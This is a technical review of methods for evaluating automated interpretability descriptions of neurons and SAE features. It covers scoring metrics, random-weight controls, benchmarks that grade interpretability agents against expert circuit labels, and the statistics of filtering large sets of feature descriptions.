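Correlation over a uniform sample did best, averaging 0.88 across models and datasets. Cosine similarity averaged 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU 0.81 each. Correlation over a top-and-random sample averaged 0.66, slightly below recall at 0.67, and rank correlation averaged 0.09.

The sanity tests only roughly predict this order. Precision fails the missing-labels test badly but got 0.80 here, almost as high as F1. Most wrong pairings in this check match a neuron with an unrelated concept, and precision rejects those easily. It has trouble with near misses, which are rarer among the pairings but are a common mistake in GPT-4's descriptions. A score therefore needs to do well on both the sanity tests and this check.

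Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using the five scores that pass and never relying on a failing one alone. They are most confident in correlation and AUPRC, because cosine similarity depended heavily on a neuron's average activation. They also say the test inputs should differ from those the describer saw. Passing is a minimum requirement, and the framework covers only descriptions of what makes a unit fire, not of its effects.

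The answers in these checks are also more reliable than in practice. A classifier's final neurons correspond to class labels, and the label tests used true labels. For a hidden neuron, a language model usually labels whether the concept is present, and its mistakes affect the score.

### How much of a neuron's effect the top examples cover

A score over the full range of activations is more useful if the lower activations matter to the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much they matter in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They set each neuron (in this network, a channel) to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the change affected the model's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images. The impact $I_k(x)$ of neuron $k$ on image $x$ is the average of the two effects, each as a share of the model's total. They then sorted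 the images by the neuron's activation, highest first, and computed

$$\mathrm{TI}_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i \le \beta |D|} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{j} |I_k(x_j)|}$$

This is the share of the neuron's total impact that comes from the top fraction $\beta$ of images in the dataset $D$. If every image had the same impact, this share would equal $\beta$.

| Top-activating images | Share of all images | Share of the neuron's impact |
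|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% |

MILAN describes a neuron from its top 15 images. Each of these has nearly nine times the impact of an average image, but together they account for about 0.25% of the neuron's impact. Impact is more concentrated in the top images in later layers. The top 10% of images account for 39% of the impact in the last block of the network, compared with 12% in the first layer.

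Lower activations matter partly because they often come from a different concept than the highest ones. For example, one neuron in the last block responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The label "snow" would fit all of its top images but miss the dog-like animals.

Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as a large weight on "dog" and a smaller one on "pet". An image–text model estimates how likely each concept is to appear in each image, and a regression then finds the few concepts and weights that best predict the neuron's activation over its whole range. To test a description, they replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the classifier's loss changed on held-out images. Their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from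 earlier methods. They simulated activations with a different model from the one that wrote the descriptions, because a misunderstanding shared by both steps would otherwise earn a good score.

The impact shares come from one image network, and the formula adds up absolute changes, so many tiny shifts on thousands of images can outweigh a few large ones that a person would care about more. Setting a channel to zero may also push the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. The figures probably don't carry over directly to SAE features, which are inactive on most tokens. Removing a feature where it is inactive changes nothing, so its impact must come from the smaller set of inputs on which it fires. Even so, a describer that is given only the inputs on which the feature fires most strongly will miss whatever it does when it fires weakly.

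### Describing networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond, because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the story to cases in which researchers run a full analysis on a system with no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation.

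Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on automated descriptions. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model;
- the model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights;
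- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the vectors that represent each token at the input);
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector each time a token appears, so it can't tell which word it is reading.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the layers of each version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and scored them by fuzzing. They report the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5.

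Descriptions of features from random networks scored close to those from trained networks, and the control scored near chance. Heap and colleagues print individual features for the largest model. In layers 0 to 16, ten randomly sampled features average 0.92 for the trained model, 0.83 for the random model with trained embeddings, and 0.51 for the control. Ten features are too few to say how large the gap between the trained and random models is. The trained model's advantage also seems to shrink with depth, since its six printed features from later layers average only 0.75.

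Many of the descriptions from random networks are correct. In layer 16 of one, a feature fires on the word "record", its description refers to that word, and it scored 0.97. Random weights don't erase the difference between words, because a random layer transforms the same word in the same way each time. Heap and colleagues give a simple version of the argument. Suppose the input vector $x$ is a mixture of a few active features from a sparse list $z$, so that $x = Dz$. A layer that multiplies by any matrix $W$ gives

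$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse list $z$ is the same, and an SAE can still find it. The score therefore reflects structure in the text that the network passes along, whether or not the network has learned anything.

Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had descriptions that scored well. One of these features responds to parts of surnames, and its description scored 0.90. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models but stayed low in random models, where most features responded to one word or a few. An average score hides this difference because a feature for the word "record" is easier to describe than one for an abstract concept, and its description scores at least as high.

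A high score didn't always mean an accurate description either. One feature in a random network fires on "hand", and its description refers to body parts or objects held in the hand, often with direct human action. Three of the five printed excerpts contain the phrase "on the other hand". The description still scored 0.92, presumably because the word "hand" in it was enough for the judge to find the right tokens.

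Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs learn something from trained models. A description score therefore needs a comparison with a random network, as a drug trial needs a placebo group. They don't rule out that SAEs do learn something, and they tested only one family of models with one describer.

### Turning the comparison into a test

*The Dead Salmons* proposes a formal version. Researchers run the same method on $B$ randomised copies of the network and count how many do at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

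$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies that score at least as high}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies the lowest possible value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

The paper tries this on linear probes, which are simpler than written descriptions. In BERT, an older language model, probes on every layer predicted whether a film review was positive far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. Probes on a small Pythia model predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and random layers reduced this to 38%. The later trained layers did clearly better than their random counterparts. The test can therefore detect learned structure, but it removes much of the apparent success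 that comes from the words themselves.

Some of these controls can take little compute. Randomly rotating the activations at one layer, for example, needs no retraining, and *The Dead Salmons* puts the compute for such controls at a single pass through the model or less. Controls for SAE descriptions take more, because each random copy needs a new SAE. Heap and colleagues report about 70 hours on one GPU for each version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so 20 copies would take roughly 1,400 hours. Each version of the smallest model took about an hour. A single random copy isn't enough for a significance test, but it would still show roughly how much of a score a method gets even on a randomized model.

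### Random features in a trained network

Randomness in the SAE is a separate problem from randomness in the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses the trained models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but restricts what the SAE can learn. In one baseline, each feature's direction stays at its random starting value. In another, the weights that determine which inputs activate the feature stay random, apart from the threshold. In a third, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

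These baselines scored 0.87 on automated descriptions, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They also did about as well on a version of the RAVEL test of editing single facts (0.73 against 0.72). If features were describable because of the directions that training finds, fixing those directions at random should have lowered the description score by far more than 0.03.

The third baseline is less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which is a large change in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Even in the first baseline, training can adjust when each feature fires, so a describer may find a real pattern. The description can then be accurate even though the feature is an arbitrary product of the SAE's starting point.

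To test whether SAEs recover a network's actual features, Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from known directions. The activations had 100 dimensions and were generated from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time. The researchers counted a direction as found if the SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it.

When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them found only 7% to 9% of the planted directions, and the fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, found 43%. The directions they found were almost all among the most frequent. When all the directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while another type, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 and still explained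 about 67% of the variance. If real SAEs behave the same way, a rare concept may have no feature of its own to describe, however good the describer is.

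## Interpretability agents marked against expert answers

Oikarinen and colleagues could check their scores because the final neurons of an image classifier have class labels. Most parts of a language model have neither a label nor a function that researchers planted, so the closest substitute for a known answer is what human experts concluded after studying the same part. Two studies from 2026 score agents against experts' conclusions. In one, an agent explains components whose roles experts have already published. In the other, agents search a large SAE for the feature that best represents a concept, and the experimenters compare each choice with an expert's.

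### Six published circuits

A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out one task. In language models, these are mostly attention heads and MLPs. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information from the tokens with the highest weights. MLPs are the parts of a layer that contain the neurons.

The best-known circuit completes sentences like the one Munigety used, in which John, who is named twice, gives a drink to Mary. In 2022, researchers traced GPT-2 small's answer, "Mary", to several groups of attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others direct attention away from "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

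*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) collected six circuits for which experts had published the components and their roles.

| Task | Model | Components | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient ("Mary") | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name the recipient | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
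| Finish a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Give the colour of an object on a table | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recall which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, receives the list of circuit components and explains them one at a time, so it doesn't have to find the circuit itself.

1. It starts with 20 example prompts. For ten of them it also gets the component's attention pattern and its logit lens output, meaning the words that the component's output points to.
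2. It writes three to five hypotheses and designs experiments to separate them, often on prompts of its own. One of its tools swaps in the component's value from another prompt, as in an interchange intervention.
3. After 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls on average, it gives a description of one to three sentences.
4. Claude then sorts the components into groups by their descriptions.

GPT-5 acts as judge, reading a description and picking the published group description that fits best. Haklay and colleagues first compute the share of components that GPT-5 places in the right group. The second score uses descriptions of whole groups. For each group the agent formed, they compute the share of its components that the experts had put in the group GPT-5 chose, then average these shares across the groups. A third score measures how closely the agent's grouping matches the experts' grouping, without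 using the judge.

The comparison system is closer to the method of Bills and colleagues. Claude receives the output of every tool on ten prompts, including swaps with randomly chosen prompts, and writes each description in one pass. Both systems scored fairly well, but neither consistently matched the experts. The agent did no better than the one-pass system, even though it made 6,382 tool calls in total.

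An agent could also score well on some of these tasks without working out what the components do. In the year task, the experts put all the heads in one group and all the MLPs in the other, and the agent knows which kind of component it is studying. In the box task, 40 of the 64 heads belong to the same group, so a judge that always chose that group would be right 63% of the time.

### Expert labels that later measurements dispute

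Experts had labelled head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M (head 2.6) a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

The label has some basis. A token usually has many earlier tokens to attend to, so 42% is far above chance, and the experts were describing the head's role in sentences like the one about Mary and John. But an agent that reported an inconsistent pattern would have described the head more accurately than the answer key did, and could have lost marks for it.

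The box task has a larger version of the same problem. Its group of 40 "value fetcher" heads should attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about and copy it to the end. The team tested all 40 on 500 prompts, and only 12 gave their highest attention to the right object more than half the time. Head 24.5 did so in 17% of prompts, and in 66% its output pointed most strongly to a wrong object. The label could still be right about the group, since the heads' combined effect can be correct even when many of them are unreliable, but the judge marks each head's description separately.

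### Marking the answer and ignoring the experiments

The judge sees only the final description. Haklay and colleagues think this hides the agent's main advantage over the one-pass system, its ability to test its ideas. For one head in the recipient circuit, the agent replaced the people with organisations ("The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to") to see whether the head depends on human names.

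The experts call head 9.9 a name mover, meaning that it copies the name. The agent concluded that the head promotes the person who isn't acting, that it doesn't work for companies, and that it carries information about position and not the name itself. The last claim fits poorly with the experts' account, but a judge choosing among six published groups would very probably still pick the name movers. The agent's score therefore wouldn't rise if its claim about companies is right or fall if its claim about position is wrong.

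One remedy is to mark the experiments. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an evaluator on Claude Code that reads a research project's report, reruns its code and fills in a checklist. The checklist covers whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether they hold for a new model or new data. The team tested the evaluator on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people.

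Human experts using the same checklist found 87 failures. The evaluator caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. Its agreement with the experts was above 80%, but fell to about 45% when it couldn't run code. In one project, an agent repeated published work on the acronym circuit and reported a correlation of 0.66 for its main measure. The rerun gave 0.72 because the original code had used only some of the examples.

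The count of 51 is probably generous. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluator three times on each project and recorded a failure if any run found one. The experts were three of the paper's authors, one assigned to each project. Rerunning the code can show that a conclusion follows from the experiments, but even a careful agent can choose the wrong experiments.

### Answers that the model already knew

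The recipient circuit in GPT-2 small is well known, and language models have seen descriptions of it in training. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to list the circuit's heads from memory, with no experiments and no web access. The answer they print puts 16 of the 18 heads in the published table in the right group, so an agent could score 89% on this task by recalling the published circuit. The answer omits the two heads that work against the name movers and adds one head that isn't in the circuit.

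GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, though less accurately. A judge that can recall the paper may accept a vague description as a match for the published one, which would raise both systems' scores.

The recall was hard to notice from outside. Claude didn't say during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, although the one-pass system called head 9.9 a "name mover". Neither system scored perfectly, so an imperfect score doesn't show that a model worked only from the evidence.

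Models can also guess the expert answer. Claude said it didn't know the box-task circuit, then outlined how such a circuit might work, and the outline broadly agreed with the published one. Few circuits have been explained, and most of the explanations use the same small set of roles, such as finding a repeated word or copying an answer to the end.

To see how much the systems relied on evidence, the team corrupted the tool outputs for the recipient task:

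$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

At $\alpha=0$ the results are intact, and at $\alpha=1$ the correct numbers are in random places. Both systems' scores dropped substantially once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so they were not simply reciting answers from memory. Below 0.7 the scores hardly changed, which could mean that the systems filled the gaps from memory or that the pattern was still visible.

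The pattern could easily have survived moderate noise. If a head puts 80% of its attention on "Mary", then at $\alpha=0.5$ "Mary" keeps about 40% and a random token gets the 40% it lost. Over ten prompts the random token keeps changing, while the recipient's name gets attention every time. The test therefore doesn't rule out that Claude was reasoning with the published answer in mind, which is the more likely way for memory to help. It also covers only one of the six tasks.

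### Swapping heads instead of consulting experts

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They make two exchanges for each pair of heads. One exchanges the weights that decide which tokens a head attends to (KQ), and the other exchanges the weights that decide what it writes (OV). The distance between the heads is

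$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\Big)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the exchange changes the model's next-word probabilities, averaged here over 40 prompts.

The team uses the silhouette score to measure how well a grouping puts nearby heads together. If $a$ is a head's average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, the head scores $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which ranges from −1 to 1. A grouping's score is the average over its heads.

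| Circuit | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent (average) | One pass (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Recipient, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups beat random ones on all five circuits, which is some evidence that both the groups and the test are sound. But 0.21 is low on a scale that goes up to 1, and the experts' groups for coloured objects are no tighter than the agents'. Groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the experts on four of the five circuits, but there was no relation on Pythia-160M.

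The test measures only the grouping, so an agent could sort the heads correctly and describe every group wrongly without losing points. The test also doesn't solve the memory problem, since an agent that recited the published groups for GPT-2 small would score 0.21. It works only for attention heads, which is presumably why the year task is missing. Two heads that do the same job in distant layers may also look different, because each reads activations in the form they take at its own layer. The team presents the test as a proof of concept, useful for choosing the most coherent of several runs.

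### Searching 131,072 features for one concept

The agents in *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) work in the opposite direction, starting from a concept, such as Portuguese, tax filing or weather forecasts, and looking for the SAE feature that best represents it. The model is Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model with 9 billion parameters, and each SAE has 131,072 features. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts and two layers of the model.

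In each request, an agent writes up to 64 test texts and asks either which features fire most on them or how strongly particular features fire. It can make any number of requests within an hour, without internet access, and then submits one feature. Ten combinations of a model and an agent tool each did every task three times.

Each concept also has an expert's feature. The experimenters compare it with the agent's on texts the agent never sees: eight that express the concept, eight close misses (such as an English sentence about Portuguese pastries) and four unrelated ones. They compute three scores.

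The rank score asks how prominent the feature is when the concept is present. On each of the eight positive texts, the team ranks all 131,072 features by activation, with the strongest first. If $r_f$ is the submitted feature's average rank and $r_{\exp}$ the expert feature's, then

$$\text{Rank}=100\times\frac{2\,r_{\exp}}{r_f+r_{\exp}}$$

A feature level with the expert's scores 100, and one that ranks ahead of it scores more.

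The activation score asks whether the feature fires more on the concept than on the other texts:

$$\text{Activation}=100\times\max(0,\ 2\,\mathrm{AUROC}-1)$$

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the share of pairs of a positive text and a control text in which the positive text has the higher activation, with ties counting half. There are 96 such pairs, so each pair in the wrong order lowers the AUROC by about one percentage point.

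The steering score asks what the feature does. The model answers 20 ordinary requests, such as "Introduce yourself in two sentences", in three conditions: unchanged, with the feature's direction added, and with a random direction of the same size added. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer expresses the concept. With $T$ for the average ratings,

$$\text{Steering}=100\times\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{T_f-\max(T_{\text{base}},T_{\text{random}})}{4}\Big)$$

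The expert's Portuguese feature scored 85, meaning that steering raised the average rating by 3.4 of the 4 possible points. The table shows six of the ten configurations. The overall score is the average of the other three scores.

| | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's features | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
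| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The best activation score, Kimi K3's 92.91, is close to the expert's 98.92. It corresponds to three or four misordered pairs per task, compared with about half a pair for the expert. The best steering score, Grok 4.6's 31.47, is little more than half the expert's 57.75. The ranking of the top few agents means little, because scores varied by two points or more between runs of most configurations.

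Newer descriptions of features also predict what makes a feature fire better than they predict its effect on the output. Here the agents also couldn't steer the model before submitting, because their tool returned only activations and ranks. Taking the best of Grok's three attempts at each task raises its steering score from 31 to 46, so it often found a feature that steers well but couldn't tell that it had. The inability to steer can't be the whole explanation, because the experts' features were also mostly chosen from activations, though with the benchmark's own texts.

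### Experiments that the agents misread

Tan and colleagues read the agents' investigations and found that in many of them the agent designed good experiments but drew the wrong conclusion. In one Portuguese run, Claude Opus 5 wrote a passage about going to a bakery and translated it into Spanish and English. The feature it was considering fired at 3.81 on the Portuguese, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English. Opus 5 submitted the feature despite its stronger response to the English. The feature had no steering effect, and the run scored 13.9 overall.

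GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with clinical symptoms. It wrote a patient history about a married accountant with no known drug allergies and included no symptoms, yet the feature fired at 70.25. GLM-5.2 called this response negligible in its report. When the team steered with the feature and asked the model to introduce itself, the model replied that it was a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

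The same agents also interpreted experimental results correctly. Opus 5 found a candidate feature for the concept "cat" that fired at 32.92 on a sentence about a pet, then tested it on "Copycat killer" (44.00) and "Catalytic converter" (24.54). It concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat" and chose the expert's feature instead.

More searching didn't reliably help. Kimi K3 ranked first with 39 test texts and 32 candidate features per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 texts and ranked seventh. Opus 5 tested 80 candidates per task. In 27 of its 60 investigations, it tested the expert's feature directly and then submitted a different one. Tan and colleagues count that as a departure from the expert's answer, but whether it was a mistake depends on how good that answer is.

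### How good the expert's features are

The feature for "cat" comes from a public preset on Neuronpedia. For the other concepts, the team followed what it calls a standard curation process. It retrieved candidates with a dozen test texts, then checked them on 20 others that the benchmark also uses to score the agents. The expert's activation score of 98.92 is therefore partly a result of checking the features on the scoring texts, and it would probably be lower on new ones.

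GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese investigation includes some fresh texts. Sol measured both the feature it later submitted and the expert's feature, without knowing that the expert's was the reference.

| Sol's test text | Expert's feature | Sol's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, about Sunday mornings | 20.96 | 7.04 |
| Portuguese, booking a restaurant table | 26.81 | 6.62 |
| English, about the Portuguese language | 33.67 | 0.00 |
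| Spanish translation of the first text | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Galician translation of the first text | 8.62 | 4.19 |
| List of Portuguese words | 23.08 | 5.04 |

The expert's feature fired more on English sentences about Portuguese than on Portuguese text. Claude Opus 4.8 found that it also fired strongly on a French sentence about Brazil. It looks like a feature for Portuguese and Portuguese-speaking countries, and its perfect activation score depends on which close misses the team included.

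Sol's feature also got a perfect activation score, and it steered slightly better than the expert's (88.75 against 85.00). But it is weak, ranking about 643rd among all the features on Portuguese text, compared with 13th for the expert's. Its rank score was therefore 4 and its overall score 64, against 95 for the expert's. Tan and colleagues reasonably argue that such a weak feature can't be the model's main representation of Portuguese, though someone who wanted to detect or produce Portuguese might still prefer it.

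On real-estate listings, the expert's feature raised the steering rating by 0.39 of the maximum, while two features that the agents chose raised it by 0.90 and 0.94. Those figures overstate how well the agents' features worked, because the steering score doesn't penalise broken text, and GPT-4o marked 33% and 53% of the answers as degenerate. But the expert's feature also scored lower on keeping to the request, with 0.5 out of 4 against 1.1 for the other two. This case is an exception. On 13 tasks where every agent departed from the reference at least once, the agents' alternatives raised the rating by only 0.10 to 0.20 on average.

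The judge, GPT-4o, is another source of uncertainty. It saw the three answers in random order without being told which was which, and rated each set twice, but no people checked its ratings. It also seems to have mixed up two of the things it was rating. When asked to explain an HTTP request, the model steered by Sol's feature answered entirely in Portuguese, yet GPT-4o gave it 2.5 out of 4 both for how Portuguese the answer was and for how well it answered. The two ratings also match on most of Sol's other answers. Steering scores may therefore partly measure how good the answers are.

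### What expert answers and planted answers can each settle

An agent that disagrees with a planted answer is nearly always wrong, except in cases like SASC's "ungrammatical" module, where the function doesn't do what its label implies. If it disagrees with an expert, either could be wrong, and someone has to run more experiments to find out, as Haklay and colleagues did for the 42% head. Agreement with an expert is also harder to interpret. The agent may have run good experiments, remembered the answer or guessed it, and the same misleading examples may have led both to the same error.

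Experimenters can avoid the memory problem by planting functions that nobody has written about, as in FIND, and they can do the same for circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* introduces a benchmark of 84 small transformers. Each starts as a short program, such as one that computes the running share of the letter "x" in a string. A compiler turns the program into a network, and further training makes the weights look more natural while keeping each component's job the same, so the correct role of all 163 components is known. The team left out the recipient task because agents might remember it.

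Four models running the same agent assigned between 67% and 79% of the components to the correct one of five role types. Always choosing the most common type would score 44%. The models' written descriptions did worse, averaging between 0.25 and 0.59 on a scale where 1 means fully correct. Because the correct answers are known, disputed labels can't explain the low scores. The stronger models usually formed reasonable hypotheses but tested them badly. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans, but only 52% of its code ran without an error.

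The same agent also explained ten components of an adding circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it got eight right, and with GPT-5.4 it got six right and three partly right. This task is closer to what people want such agents for, but the answer key is again a published paper that the models may have read.

Marking against expert answers can show that an agent has matched the experts, but an answer better than theirs looks like a mistake. Sol's Portuguese feature lost nearly all of its rank score because it fired more weakly than the expert's, although it steered slightly better. Similarly, an agent that noticed the 42% head's inconsistency could lose marks for being right. The steering score avoids this problem because it measures a feature's effect on the model without reference to the expert's choice, which is how the stronger real-estate features were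 found.

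## How much trust a large set of descriptions deserves

The tests so far indicate fairly clearly that a large set of unchecked descriptions, such as a database of 100,000 described features, is good enough for searching and getting ideas but not for deciding which parts of a model to change. It is weaker still as evidence that a model lacks some trait.

### What a benchmark result implies about real neurons

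A describer's failure on a simple planted function is a reason not to rely on it for real neurons with functions of that kind. Passing shows only that it can handle functions like the planted ones. Schwettmann and colleagues say that FIND's functions exercise abilities needed to understand real networks, but those abilities may not be enough.

Distrusting a describer because it failed on planted functions assumes that real neurons are at least as hard to describe. They usually are, because a planted function has a clean rule and a real neuron may not. But a describer sometimes fails on a benchmark because it lacks evidence it would have in practice. GPT-4 did badly on FIND's concept neurons largely because it had no examples to start from, and describers of real neurons nearly always have some. The answer key can also be wrong, as it may have been for SASC's "ungrammatical" module.

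A failure on a planted function matters for real neurons if its cause would also be present there. Missed conditions are the clearest case. GPT-4 missed the negation in OpenAI's stopping puzzle, and GPT-5.1 left fields out of Pando's rules. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake on a real GPT-2 XL neuron when it described the neuron as "days of the week" and overlooked the word "on".

One objection to the argument from success is that planted functions are unlike real neurons. Schwettmann and colleagues partly answer it by modelling FIND's functions on phenomena that researchers had found in real networks, such as neurons that respond to several concepts. They also point out that almost every automated method has to describe a black box at some stage. This shows that planted functions resemble real neurons in kind, but not that the kinds occur in the same proportions. Suppose a describer gets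 90% of single-concept neurons right and 20% of all others. If half of the real neurons respond to a single concept, it will describe 55% of all the neurons correctly, but if only a fifth do, it will describe 34% correctly. A benchmark can provide the two accuracy rates, but the share of single-concept neurons has to come from a study of the real network.

Every planted function also has a correct description, whereas a real feature may have none. For *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three experts sort the 16,384 features of one SAE on Gemma-2-9b, using an interface that shows each feature's activating text beside three automatic descriptions. In their final counts, the experts judged 45% to 51% of the features well explained and 43% to 46% "noisy", meaning that the activating text had no coherent pattern.

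Those shares are rough. Each expert gave final labels by hand to only 85 to 106 features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Among the hand-labelled features, 18% to 24% were noisy. The interface had picked many of these features because they were hard to classify, so neither figure comes from a representative sample. But if even a fifth of features have no pattern, a describer that identifies every planted function correctly will still write a fifth of its descriptions for features that have no pattern to describe.

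### How much a good score raises the odds

People who can't check every description often keep only those that score well. The value of this depends on how many right and wrong descriptions the cut-off lets through, and on how many were right to begin with. Let $r$ be the share of descriptions that are right, $s$ the share of right ones that pass, and $f$ the share of wrong ones that pass. Then the share of passing descriptions that are right is

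$$\frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)f}$$

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 descriptions, half are right, and a score passes 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It passes 45,000 right descriptions and 15,000 wrong ones, so filtering by the score cuts the error rate from 50% to 25% but discards 5,000 right descriptions.

Kim and colleagues provide something closer to real pass rates. They compared a rule based only on scores with a reference set of 233 features, which one team member labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The rule accepted 84% of the features labelled well explained, but also 58% of those labelled noisy. The table applies both pairs of rates to three starting points.

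| Share right before filtering | Share right after (90% and 30% pass) | Share right after (84% and 58% pass) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 27% |
| 50% | 75% | 59% |
| 80% | 92% | 85% |

With the second pair of rates, the filter hardly helps. This result is probably too pessimistic, because the reference set contains many borderline features and the cut-off was lenient, at an average score of 0.35 where guessing gives 0.5. The last column also treats every wrong description as a description of a noisy feature.

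A score's value can't replace these rates. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* score, for instance, averages two success rates, one on passages where the feature fires and one on passages where it doesn't. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean the description has an 85% chance of being right. The site's list of recently scored descriptions includes "Mentions uses, applications, and potential of something", and it's hard to say what would count as a mistake there.

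Benchmarks with known answers could supply the missing rates at which correct and wrong descriptions pass a score. An experimenter who has planted a function can write a correct description and several wrong ones, score them all, and count how many of each pass. The wrong ones should be near misses like those describers produce, such as "years" for a function that responds only to wrong years, because unrelated descriptions fail almost any score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng's tests of 18 scores on neurons with a known concept come closest to this.

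The choice of test passages also changes the rates. A 2026 LessWrong post, *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, describes using three methods to label 40 features. All three came out near chance on two standard scores. One method had read the five strongest activations, but the test used the sixth to the fifteenth. One label named Redbubble, an online shop for printed goods. It fitted the top three passages, but the eighth was about an Indian bandit. The author concluded that the split was inadequate. Many of the same labels would probably have passed if scored on the strongest passages.

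### Finding ten features in a million

Some searches are for a handful of features, such as those that fire when a model is deceiving someone. Suppose ten features in a million matter and the describer labels all ten correctly, but it also gives 0.1% of the others a label that makes them look important. That would be a very good error rate, but it would add about 1,000 false leads, so only about 1% of the 1,010 flagged features would matter. These numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on their exact values. For half of the flagged features to matter, the describer could mislabel only one feature in 100,000 this way. Showing with 95% confidence that its error rate is that low would take about 300,000 random checks with no errors.

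The search is still useful because it has cut a million candidates to about a thousand, which someone can check. Whether checking them is worthwhile depends on the costs. In Munigety's customer-service example, a missed error costs \$50, a false alarm costs \$0.42, and the model errs on 2% of queries. With no monitor, the errors cost \$1,000 per 1,000 queries. The best monitor built on SAE features reduces that to \$8.96, though the costs are assumptions and the monitor was tested on a small model and a single task. At those prices, an alarm is worth acting on if it has more than a 0.8% chance of being real, so a 1% chance is just enough. It would not be enough if acting on a false alarm meant retraining a model.

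Checking the flagged features removes false leads, but it doesn't find important features with harmless-looking labels. If the describer mislabels five of the ten, those five stay among the roughly 999,000 that nobody examines.
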